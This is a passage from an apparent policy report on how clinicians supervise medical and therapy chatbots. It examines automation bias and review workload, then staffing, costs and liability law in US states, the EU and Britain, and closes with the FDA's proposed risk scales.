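Citations have a similar weakness. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone and then showed them an AI's answers with its sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported each answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they responded to the AI's mistakes depended heavily on the citations.

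| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been the more plausible ones anyway. Still, a supervisor who sees a reference beside a chatbot's advice about a drug should open it and check that it concerns that drug and that kind of patient.

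Some cases are hard even without misleading advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI help, most of them experienced lung specialists, chose the best treatment in only 47% of deliberately complex cases. Even a diligent supervisor can't reliably correct a chatbot on a question she would get wrong herself, so services should choose supervisors who know the subject. For example, a family doctor may be able to check advice about blood pressure but not a chatbot that treats eating disorders.

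In 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, a language model advised clinicians while they saw patients. Independent physicians later found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) also appeared in the clinician's final notes. Some clinicians might have made the same decision without the AI. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and investigators attributed no serious harm to the system.

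*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that clinicians in Kenya also ignored many of the system's useful recommendations. They reported losing confidence in it when its answers didn't fit the case. A supervisor who distrusts everything a chatbot writes will delete good advice along with the bad, as some of g-AMIE's supervisors seem to have done.

### Time to think

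Reviewing a draft often takes only slightly less time than writing a reply. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which implies that a reply takes nearly five minutes. A physician with 50 messages a day would save about 17 minutes. A doctor who saves much more may have been unusually slow at writing replies, or may have stopped checking the drafts.

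Supervising clinicians spend much of their time tidying up AI drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can leave doctors with more editing to do. It covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited answers for cataract patients in India found the drafts mostly accurate but complained that they spread one or two sentences of content over several paragraphs. Some included instructions to fast before surgery, which is right for a general anaesthetic but not for the local one these patients would have.

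Long drafts are a safety problem. A doctor who has to cut four paragraphs to two is focusing on style, and may feel that she has reviewed the message thoroughly because she has changed so much of it. The number of edits is therefore only a rough guide to whether a supervisor is reading carefully.

Hurrying may also make mistakes worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement because the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't change that share, but participants' estimates seemed further from the truth, though the experiment had too little data to test this difference formally. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show that these experts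 were better at resisting wrong advice than Biro's physicians.

### Authority to overrule the chatbot

Most supervising clinicians have the formal authority to overrule an AI, but using it can be difficult. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks being blamed if the AI turns out to be right. Agreeing is therefore easier, even when she is fairly sure the AI is wrong.

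A clinician who supervises a therapy chatbot could face the same pressure. Suppose a patient's depression score is improving, but he has started talking to the chatbot instead of his wife, so the clinician wants to suspend it. She has to persuade the patient, and perhaps a manager who counts active users. If the chatbot's maker employs her, as Limbic employs its supervising clinicians, she may also worry about being the colleague who keeps switching the product off.

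I expect this to matter, but there is little direct evidence. A service could collect some by recording each time a supervisor stops the chatbot, how long the change takes to reach the patient, and whether anyone reverses the decision.

### The objection that review is a formality

Critics conclude from results like these that supervision mainly serves to protect the companies by having a clinician take the blame when something goes wrong. Toro-Tobon argues that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls the arrangement "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians' working constraints leave them no room to really question an AI's output. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, adds that doctors are poorly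 prepared for this responsibility.

Another objection is that the supervisor may make good advice worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same systems. The supervisors' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses are an example.

Critics are right that a clinician's presence proves very little, but the physicians in Biro's study caught a third of the errors. If a service's chatbot wrote 30 dangerous messages a year, catching a third of them would protect ten patients. Review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it introduces and nobody uses it to justify releasing a worse chatbot. It could also work much better than it did in these experiments, where most reviewers had no help.

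### Ways to improve review

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The software might hide the chatbot's draft until the doctor has typed her own answer, or ask her why the draft could be wrong. *AI Watchdog*, which summarises this research, reports that in one-off decisions, such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

 

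The evidence for clinicians is mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps did not reduce bias when 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who had to make their own assessment took longer but were no better at overseeing the AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the steps that work best also tend to annoy people. A doctor who must justify each of 50 messages a day will probably start pasting in the same reason. It makes more sense to require a reason only for high-stakes advice, such as a change of dose or a decision not to send someone to hospital.

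Software can also highlight the parts of a reply that most need checking. Biro and Ratwani suggest marking medication names. Other researchers have built tools that mark the phrases with the highest model uncertainty. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents one such tool, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. These tools also work least well when a model repeatedly generates the same false claim with low uncertainty. Highlighting would not have helped with the ketoacidosis draft, because the important words were missing. A short checklist beside the patient's original message might have helped if it included the question "Does any symptom need care today?" *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends checking patient messages for urgency and warning symptoms, but acknowledges that its proposed safeguards are untested.

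Planting errors is the most useful way for a service to check whether its supervisors are paying attention. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff watch. A chatbot service could occasionally add an invented conversation containing a known mistake to a supervisor's queue, and tell her right after her decision whether she had caught it. The patient must be invented too, so that a missed error can't reach anybody.

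Planting errors would directly measure how often supervisors notice them, while approval times and edit counts give only indirect evidence. If a supervisor caught 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate would probably lie between 27% and 73%, so a service would need a few months of results before drawing conclusions about one person. By pooling results, it could draw conclusions about its supervisors as a group much sooner. Planted errors might also keep supervisors alert by making mistakes more common, although nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians who supervise chatbots.

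Simple warnings may help a little. In experiments with people who weren't medical experts, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The results from the trained physicians in Pakistan are a reason not to expect too much from warnings.

All these measures take time, which a service has to set aside. A supervisor who reads transcripts between appointments will drop the checklist first when the clinic runs late. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) says in its proposed policy that clinician review works only if the clinician can understand the system and use it appropriately. Supervisors need paid hours to learn how the chatbot fails as well as to read what it writes.

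### How many patients one clinician can supervise

Suppose, as an example, that a service has 300 patients who each have four conversations a week with a chatbot, and that a clinician needs three minutes to read each one. Reading everything takes

300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours a week

That would take two clinicians, each spending 30 hours a week just reading transcripts. Three minutes may be too short an estimate. Therabot's users sent about 11 messages on each day they used it. If a typical message had 20 words and a typical reply 60, a day's conversation would have almost 900 words and take nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

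The total leaves out everything the clinician does after reading. At the alert rate in the earlier crisis-detection example, a clinician supervising 300 patients would also spend about five hours a week on phone calls, mostly to people who turn out to be safe.

Reading a random 10% of conversations cuts the 60 hours to six, but nine in ten isolated errors will be in conversations nobody reads. The clinician will also miss some of the errors in the conversations she reads. The last column of this table uses the detection rate from Biro's simulation, which was one error in three.

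| What the clinician reads | Hours a week | Isolated errors in the conversations she reads | Isolated errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 conversations | 60 | 100% | 33% |
| A random 10% | 6 | 10% | 3% |
| The 10% that software ranks as riskiest, if they contain 70% of the errors | 6 | 70% | 23% |

Ranking conversations by risk gives much better results for the same hours of review, provided the software finds 70% of the errors. The service can check this only by also reading some conversations the software rated as safe.

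Random samples are better at finding faults that recur. Suppose an update causes the chatbot to give the same bad advice in 2% of conversations, or 24 a week. A 10% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If the clinician recognises one in three, she has a 56% chance of noticing the fault in the first week and about an 80% chance by the end of the second. By then, around 48 conversations will have contained the bad advice, so sampling protects future patients more than current ones.

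A therapist with 40 patients who use a companion between sessions would need eight hours a week, on top of her appointments, to read all their conversations. Because she knows these patients, she may read faster or notice more, but few therapists have a spare day each week, so most will read summaries or excerpts.

A service can have nurses or trained assistants read conversations first and send the difficult ones to a doctor. This saves doctors' time, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin caution that triage can reduce the alerts physicians receive while moving the work elsewhere. The service still needs to include that work in staff hours.

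At the FDA's meeting in November 2025, a Dr Liran asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human-in-the-loop" requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick answered as chief executive of Gray Sky AI, whose app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. According to the FDA, Chick said that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be accountable when they can't meet their responsibilities.

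The first half of that answer is sensible, but a fixed ratio of patients to clinicians would be easy to get wrong. Three hundred patients who each check in once a week need 15 hours of reading a week, while 300 who chat daily need 105. A rule based on hours of review per 100 conversations would match the workload better, and planting errors would show whether reviewers catch them. The second half could punish the wrong person, such as a counsellor who has 900 patients because her employer won't hire anyone else.

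### What supervision costs and who pays

Supervision can cost as much as a chatbot saves. In *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025), the Peterson Health Technology Institute assessed 15 digital products and estimated their effect on a commercial insurer's total health spending over one year.

| Type of product | Estimated price | Net change in spending per member per month |
|---|---|---|
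| Self-guided lessons and activities | $2 per member per month | −$0.30 |
| Prescription software | $280 per course of treatment | −$0.72 |
| Blended care, with therapists and psychiatrists | $6 per member per month, plus about $792 a year in therapy for each engaged user | +$2.10 |

Blended care would cost an insurer with a million members about $25 million more a year, while self-guided products would save it about $3.6 million. Among people new to therapy, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell somewhat more with blended care (7.7 points) than with self-guided products (6.9 points), but most of the product-specific studies of blended care had no comparison group.

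Much of the extra cost comes from how companies charge. According to PHTI, blended services usually bill an employer for every employee, including those who never open the app. At $6 a month, that is $72 a year for each employee. Before any therapy, the yearly access fee comes to $1,440 per user if one employee in 20 uses the service, or $360 if one in five does. PHTI suggests lowering prices or charging only for people who use the service.

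These figures don't directly show what a supervised chatbot would cost, because clinicians in blended care are paid to treat patients, while a supervisor mostly reads conversations. In the earlier example, reading all of one patient's conversations takes 12 minutes a week. If a clinician's time costs $100 an hour, that reading costs $160 over an eight-week course, more than half the price of the prescription software. Reading a 10% sample costs $16. A company that competes on price therefore has a strong reason to have clinicians read only a sample, and buyers should ask whether it does.

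Bradley Karlin, of the government health research agency ARPA-H, told the FDA's committee that US insurers favoured prescription software the FDA had cleared and did not yet cover fully standalone conversational tools. They wanted evidence from ordinary practice as well as trials, and worried that generative AI would increase engagement without improving health.

Since January 2025, Medicare has paid clinicians for supplying certain FDA-authorised mental health devices and for managing their use, which includes reviewing the data that patients generate. It pays for each 20 minutes of management in a month, provided the clinician communicates with the patient at least once that month. Therapy chatbots that use generative AI don't qualify, because the FDA hasn't authorised any.

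If Medicare extended the same rule to supervised chatbots, a clinician who spent about 52 minutes a month reading all of a patient's conversations could bill for two blocks. One who read a 10% sample would spend about five minutes a month on the average patient, and even adding a ten-minute phone call would not be enough to bill for one block. Clinics would then have a reason to read a lot or not to supervise at all, although reading a well-chosen sample might be the best use of clinicians' limited time.

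## Who is responsible when a supervised chatbot causes harm

A 46-year-old man with depression uses a therapy chatbot that a psychiatrist prescribed. At 2 a.m. he writes that he has sorted out his papers, given his dog to his sister and finally feels calm. The chatbot congratulates him on getting organised and sends no alert. A psychologist is due to read the conversation at 9 a.m., and nobody at the clinic is on call before then. At 5 a.m. he tries to kill himself, and he survives with permanent injuries.

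Giving away a pet and suddenly feeling calm are well-known warning signs, and the psychologist would probably have recognised them. The man could sue the psychologist, the psychiatrist, the clinic that employs them both and the chatbot's developer. Under American law, which varies by state, each claim would have a different legal basis.

### The prescriber and the supervising clinician

The claim against either clinician would be for professional negligence. The man would have to show that the clinician owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional in the same position, and injured him as a result. Both clinicians were treating him, so the duty is easy to establish.

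Most of the psychiatrist's duties to the patient arose before the patient's first conversation with the chatbot. The psychiatrist had to assess him properly, follow the maker's instructions about whom to exclude, explain when a human would read the messages, and agree on a crisis plan with him. If the patient had mentioned recent suicidal thoughts and the psychiatrist prescribed the chatbot anyway, the negligence claim is strong. If the assessment was careful and the risk looked low, the injury alone doesn't prove negligence, because a patient's risk can change within weeks.

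The psychologist kept to her schedule, so a court is unlikely to blame her for failing to read a 2 a.m. message before 9. It would look at what she had seen earlier. If Monday's transcript showed the man asking how to find a home for his dog, and she spent 20 seconds reviewing it, she might well be liable. The court could also ask whether a careful psychologist would have left this patient's messages unread for several hours every night.

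Courts usually learn what careful professionals do from expert witnesses, but few clinicians have supervised a chatbot, so the experts would have to rely on the product's label, professional guidance and the research trials. The man's lawyer would point out that staff in the Therabot trial read messages almost as they arrived. The clinic's lawyer would answer that trials have more staff than ordinary clinics, and that most depressed outpatients have nobody reading what they write at night. Both arguments are reasonable. Courts have long decided negligence cases about doctors who relied on tests, devices and colleagues, but no American appeals court seems to have ruled on how closely a clinician must check a therapy chatbot.

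Causation could defeat the claim even if somebody was clearly careless. Most courts ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Take the figures from the earlier crisis example, in which a clinician sees 90% of alerts in time and 70% of patients answer the phone, and suppose that the call prevents 70% of the injuries. If the chatbot had sent an alert, the chance of preventing this injury was then

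0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44

At 44%, the man loses in a court that applies the usual test. But some states compensate patients for a lost chance, and he might recover about 44% of his losses there.

### The clinic

An employer generally has to pay for harm caused by its employees' negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. If a patient is harmed because a psychologist only skimmed a chatbot's transcript, the clinic that employs her is liable along with her. The rule doesn't clearly cover the chatbot's own mistakes, because a chatbot isn't an employee and courts haven't yet decided whether to treat it like one.

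Many states also hold hospitals directly responsible for safe staffing and procedures. This looks like the man's best claim. His clinic let depressed patients talk to a chatbot all night but had nobody assigned to respond until morning, so even a perfect alert would have gone unanswered until then. The clinic could have joined an on-call service or switched off open conversation overnight.

The clinic would also struggle to argue that the miss was unforeseeable. Jacobson wrote in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' collection that there is "no scenario" in which generative AI can safely treat diagnosed mental health conditions fully independently. This chatbot was doing roughly that from the end of the working day until 9 a.m.

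If the developer also employs the clinicians, as Limbic does, the patient has fewer possible defendants. Such a company can't blame the clinic for understaffing or the psychologist for failing to catch a problem that its software also missed.

### The company that made the chatbot

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. In many states, a claim over a defective design requires evidence that a safer design was feasible. One missed message doesn't show that one was, since even a good detector misses some. The man's lawyers would want the company's internal tests. If these showed that another setting would have caught messages like his with a few more false alarms, the claim would be much stronger.

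A plaintiff claiming product liability would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, because American courts have often treated software and written advice as services or ideas. Courts have tested this theory against chatbots further than any other. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of an AI companion after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The case also did not involve a clinician, since none had prescribed or supervised the app.

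The company may also argue that it warned the psychiatrist the chatbot could miss signs of suicide risk. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber, who can weigh the risk and explain it. Courts have applied the rule to drugs and implants for decades, but apparently never to a therapy chatbot.

The rule fits a pill better than a chatbot. A drug company rarely speaks to the patient, while this company's software talks to him every night and could repeat the warning whenever he opens it. Courts have limited the rule before. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court declined to apply it fully to a contraceptive that the maker had advertised directly to women. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot, Washington's highest court held that the maker had to warn the hospital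 that bought the machine, even if it had warned the surgeon. On that reasoning, the company should have told the clinic as well as the psychiatrist what the chatbot misses at night.

### Developers, deployers and the shield of authorisation

At the FDA committee's meeting in November 2025, committee member Dr Clarkson complained that nobody had defined who would be accountable once such devices reached the market. According to the FDA, Jacobson answered that developers should be mainly accountable when their tool directly causes harm, although misuse by others makes accountability harder to assign. He also warned against expecting perfection and compared the tools to self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers.

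Jacobson's answer fits the case in which the chatbot missed a message, since only the developer could have improved the detector. It fits less well when an alert reached an empty office, because the developer might have sold the chatbot on the condition that someone would answer alerts day and night.

Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, said that the organisations that deploy AI currently usually carry the liability, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice arrangements. He proposed actuarial models of the risk, along with indemnification, in which a developer agrees by contract to cover a clinic's legal losses.

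An insurer would need to know how often serious harm occurs before it could set a price. If one course of treatment in 10,000 led to a $1 million payout, insurance would cost at least $100 per patient, more than a third of the $280 price of a course of prescription software. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would cost at least $10. Trials so far have been much too small to tell these rates apart, which may explain why developers are slow to offer indemnities.

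Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, feared that companies would use FDA authorisation of an autonomous device to avoid liability, making it harder for injured people to get compensation. How much protection authorisation gives a company depends on the type of review. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims against a device that came through the less demanding 510(k) process. The law is less settled for De Novo review, which covers new kinds of lower-risk device and is a likely route for a therapy chatbot.

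Patient advocates therefore face an awkward choice. Zuckerman told the same meeting that 510(k) review was inappropriate for these chatbots and that they should go through De Novo or premarket approval, with randomised trials. Premarket approval would probably produce the best evidence, but it would also give the company its strongest defence against the man in this case. No generative AI therapy device has been authorised yet, so no company can currently use that defence.

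### What Illinois lets a therapist delegate

State legislatures haven't settled who is liable. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had considered bills on liability for AI harm that year, but none had passed one by publication. State laws on AI therapy mostly say what a clinician may let the software do. An injured patient can still cite a violation of these laws in a lawsuit, because many courts treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence.

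The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative and supplementary support, and holds them fully responsible for everything the AI produces. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data for signs of progress, and finding referrals. If a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first agree in writing to that specific use, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement.

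A therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

Only the third ban has an exception for review. Therapeutic communication includes reassuring someone in distress, so the psychologist in this case couldn't lawfully let the chatbot hold the 2 a.m. conversation in Illinois, even if she read it at 9 or watched it live. The law is less clear about replies that a therapist approves before they are sent. The third ban implies that a therapist may use an AI's treatment plan after checking it, but another part of the law lets therapists use AI only for the two kinds of support, and neither includes therapeutic communication.

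Read literally, the fourth ban also covers software that looks for suicidal intent, so a therapist might break the law by using a tool that could warn them that a client is in danger. The legislature was probably thinking of software that is supposed to read a client's feelings, and it could easily have written an exception for safety alerts.

The Illinois law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its four bans don't apply to psychiatrists. But the law also allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public, which, taken literally, would stop psychiatrists from practising psychotherapy. The legislature can't have meant that, and more likely wanted to leave physicians to their own licensing rules. A psychiatrist who wants to supervise a therapy chatbot in Illinois should get legal advice first.

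The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. None of that goes to the patient.

### Colorado and the other states

Colorado allows more than Illinois does. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), an AI system may take part in therapeutic communication if the client, the AI and the professional all interact in real time. The law requires "active participation", and reviewing an interaction afterwards isn't enough. A clinician who watched silently, like the physicians in the Boston study of AMIE, might not meet this requirement.

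The law exempts tools for therapeutic homework, mood monitoring, safety planning and preparing for sessions, provided that they don't diagnose or treat a mental health disorder and clearly disclose that they don't replace clinical care. An AI companion used between appointments could qualify if it only provides worksheets. The exemption for FDA-authorised products also rules out diagnosing or treating a mental health disorder, so it excludes any chatbot that the FDA authorises to treat depression.

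Colorado's law also has a section on misleading advertising, which doesn't make clinicians liable for defects that are the developer's or deployer's fault. This gives the psychologist only limited protection, because it doesn't prevent an ordinary negligence claim against her.

Vermont may be the most open to supervised chatbots among the states that restricted them in 2026. Its new law lets companies offer mental health services only through a mental health professional or as part of an approved study (Vermont Legislature, 2026). Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law if they review and approve the services, and the law specifically includes FDA-authorised software that a professional prescribes or recommends. The law doesn't specify when the review must happen, so a clinic could argue that a review at 9 a.m. is soon enough, while the injured man could argue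 that nobody can approve a conversation that has already taken place.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists these two laws with those of Maine, Rhode Island and Tennessee. Pluribus News' *States crack down on AI therapy* (2025) reported that Nevada and Illinois banned AI therapists in 2025. Nevada's law allows therapists to use AI for administrative work but not in direct care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates companies' disclosures, advertising and data handling.

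| State | Could a therapist let the chatbot talk at 2 a.m. and read the conversation at 9? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Yes, if the company follows the rules on disclosure, advertising and privacy | In force since May 2025 |
| Nevada | No | In force since July 2025 |
| Illinois | No | In force since August 2025 |
| Vermont | Perhaps, if later review counts as approval | In force since 17 June 2026 |
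| Tennessee | The law bans AI that poses as a qualified professional, which is a different matter | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | Probably not, since a licensed professional must deliver the therapy | In force since 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | No for treatment; some homework and wellness tools are exempt | In force since 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Doubtful; a licensed professional must conduct the therapy | In force from 1 January 2027 |
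| California | Unclear | New law in force from 1 January 2027 |

Most of these laws are about therapy. If the chatbot had instead missed signs of a heart attack in a man with indigestion, they would hardly apply, and his case would be decided under the general rules.

### California's laws and vetoes

California nearly followed Illinois with Senate Bill 903, which would have stopped licensed professionals from letting AI interact with clients independently, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records only one legislator voting against it in the final votes, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he found the bill too broad, partly because it required professionals to approve routine screening results directly.

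The governor signed AB 1979, which covers medicine in general, on the same day. It requires clinics to take reasonable steps to protect a professional's independent judgement when AI informs care. Clinics also may not use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for licence holders, according to CalMatters. The injured man would argue that the chatbot was independently providing therapy at 2 a.m., while the clinic would argue that a psychologist supervised it. The law doesn't seem to settle how late a review can be before the software counts as independent.

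A second new law, SB 503, is about bias, but it could also help patients prove what a clinic knew. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* reports that developers must tell buyers how they evaluated a clinical decision support system, what its limitations are and how to monitor it. A clinic that had read about missed warnings and still had no one on duty at night would have little excuse. The law covers AI that aids clinical decisions, so it might apply to a chatbot that flags patients for a clinician but not to one that only talks to patients.

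California already prevents a company from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but the company can still try to blame the clinician for not overriding the AI. AB 2575 would have blocked one form of that defence, the argument that the clinician's failure was a new cause that ended the company's liability, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*. Newsom vetoed that bill too. His message objected to its protections for workers against retaliation and didn't mention the defence.

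That veto matters little if a patient is harmed at 5 a.m., before anyone could use it. It matters more if the psychologist reads the conversation at 9, misses the warning, and the patient is harmed at noon, because the company can then argue that she was the last person able to prevent the injury. Reviewers often overlook errors, so a developer that sells clinician review as a safeguard should expect some misses. It seems unfair to let each one cancel the developer's own responsibility.

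The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) records a concern that an early version of the bill's protections for clinicians would shield employees from professional accountability and place it all on the employer. The legislature then amended the bill to state that workers must still meet the standard of care.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, also lets families sue operators that don't follow its safety rules, according to Senator Padilla's office. The man could use it only if his therapy chatbot counts as a companion chatbot.

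### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. In the 2 a.m. case, this would shift attention from the psychologist's attentiveness to the clinic's staffing.

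The EU AI Act's oversight duty isn't yet in force for medical devices. It was due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028 at the latest. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in May that lawmakers had reached political agreement on a package amending the act. A European patient harmed in December 2026 therefore can't rely on the duty.

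New European compensation rules will take effect sooner, with the revised Product Liability Directive covering products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, so a European patient would not have to argue that a chatbot is one, a question still disputed in American courts. It also counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. Courts may presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and the product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

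Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device, and holds the manufacturer responsible for showing that it is safe and for reporting serious incidents. The MHRA doesn't decide who compensates a patient. In 2025 it set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which asked the public, among other things, how to divide responsibility among companies, health organisations and individual clinicians. For now, a patient harmed while using an NHS hospital's service would normally claim against the NHS trust, not against the psychologist personally.

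### What professional bodies expect

Professional bodies generally expect clinicians to take responsibility for the AI they use. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations. It considers it a breach of professional duty not to apply human judgement to AI output. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance likewise leaves final decisions with the psychologist. In Britain, the General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

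This guidance works well for a tool that makes a recommendation for a clinician to review before anything is done, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot that has already sent 30 replies by the time the psychologist arrives at work. A large service might reasonably ask a supervisor to read a 10% sample of the replies, but she would then apply no judgement to the other 90%.

The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for the system's own failures, and should accept that liability and carry insurance. This policy doesn't fit the man's case neatly either, because his chatbot worked autonomously at 2 a.m. but had a supervisor at 9.

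A clinic can reduce the uncertainty with a contract that states who answers alerts at each hour and who pays if the software misses one. Before agreeing to supervise, the psychologist should ask to see the contract and have her own duties in writing, including the hours when she isn't responsible for reading anything. The man could still sue any of them, but the contract can settle how they divide the costs.

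## Monitoring a chatbot in use and deciding when to reduce supervision

A psychologist who reads one patient's conversations is supervising that patient's care, but somebody also has to monitor the chatbot across all its patients. A fault that is obvious in 40,000 conversations can look like an isolated mistake in 400.

Suppose 100 clinicians supervise 10,000 patients, who have 40,000 conversations a week with the same chatbot. After an update, the chatbot starts telling some patients on blood thinners that ibuprofen is safe for them, when it could cause serious bleeding. This happens in one conversation in 5,000, or eight times a week. A clinician who reads all 400 of her own patients' conversations will come across the error about once every 12 weeks. If she recognises one error in three, like the physicians in Biro's simulation, she will notice it about every nine months. She will correct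 the advice, phone the patient and probably think no more about it. If all 100 clinicians reported the errors they noticed to one person, that person would hear about two or three in the first week.

A chatbot's performance can also drift, or change over time, because of updates or changes in who uses it. The developer may rewrite the chatbot's instructions, or the company that supplies the underlying language model may replace that model. A newer model is usually better overall but can still be worse at one task, such as recognising a veiled mention of suicide. A clinic might also first offer the chatbot to office workers in their thirties and later to people over 75, who take more medicines and describe their symptoms differently.

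### Two scales of risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper, covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It poses 26 questions, and the agency took comments until 19 October. The paper isn't draft or final guidance, and the FDA has left open whether its current legal powers cover the ideas in it. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper about AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later.

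The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on it:

- information that doesn't direct anyone to do anything, such as a risk score for heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
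- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Actions include diagnosing a condition, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. The second scale is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even if the software acts just as independently in both cases.

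The FDA hasn't rated any of the chatbots in this table, so the placements are approximate.

| Chatbot | Independence | Consequence of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alan's Mo, under its 2026 terms | Information, some of which directs an action | Limited for most questions, severe for a few |
| g-AMIE | Action under supervision, since a doctor authorises its diagnosis and plan | Severe if both miss an emergency |
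| Therabot | Information that directs an action, such as trying an exercise | Severe if it misses a suicidal patient |
| UpDoc | Between information that directs an action and autonomous action | Severe, because the drug is insulin |

UpDoc is the hardest to classify. It only tells the patient how much insulin to take, and he injects it himself. But he is at home in the evening with no way to check the dose, and his doctor doesn't approve most of the changes, so the app's instruction is close to an action. The FDA seems to recognise this problem. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency rates advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as high risk even when the software only gives information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating.

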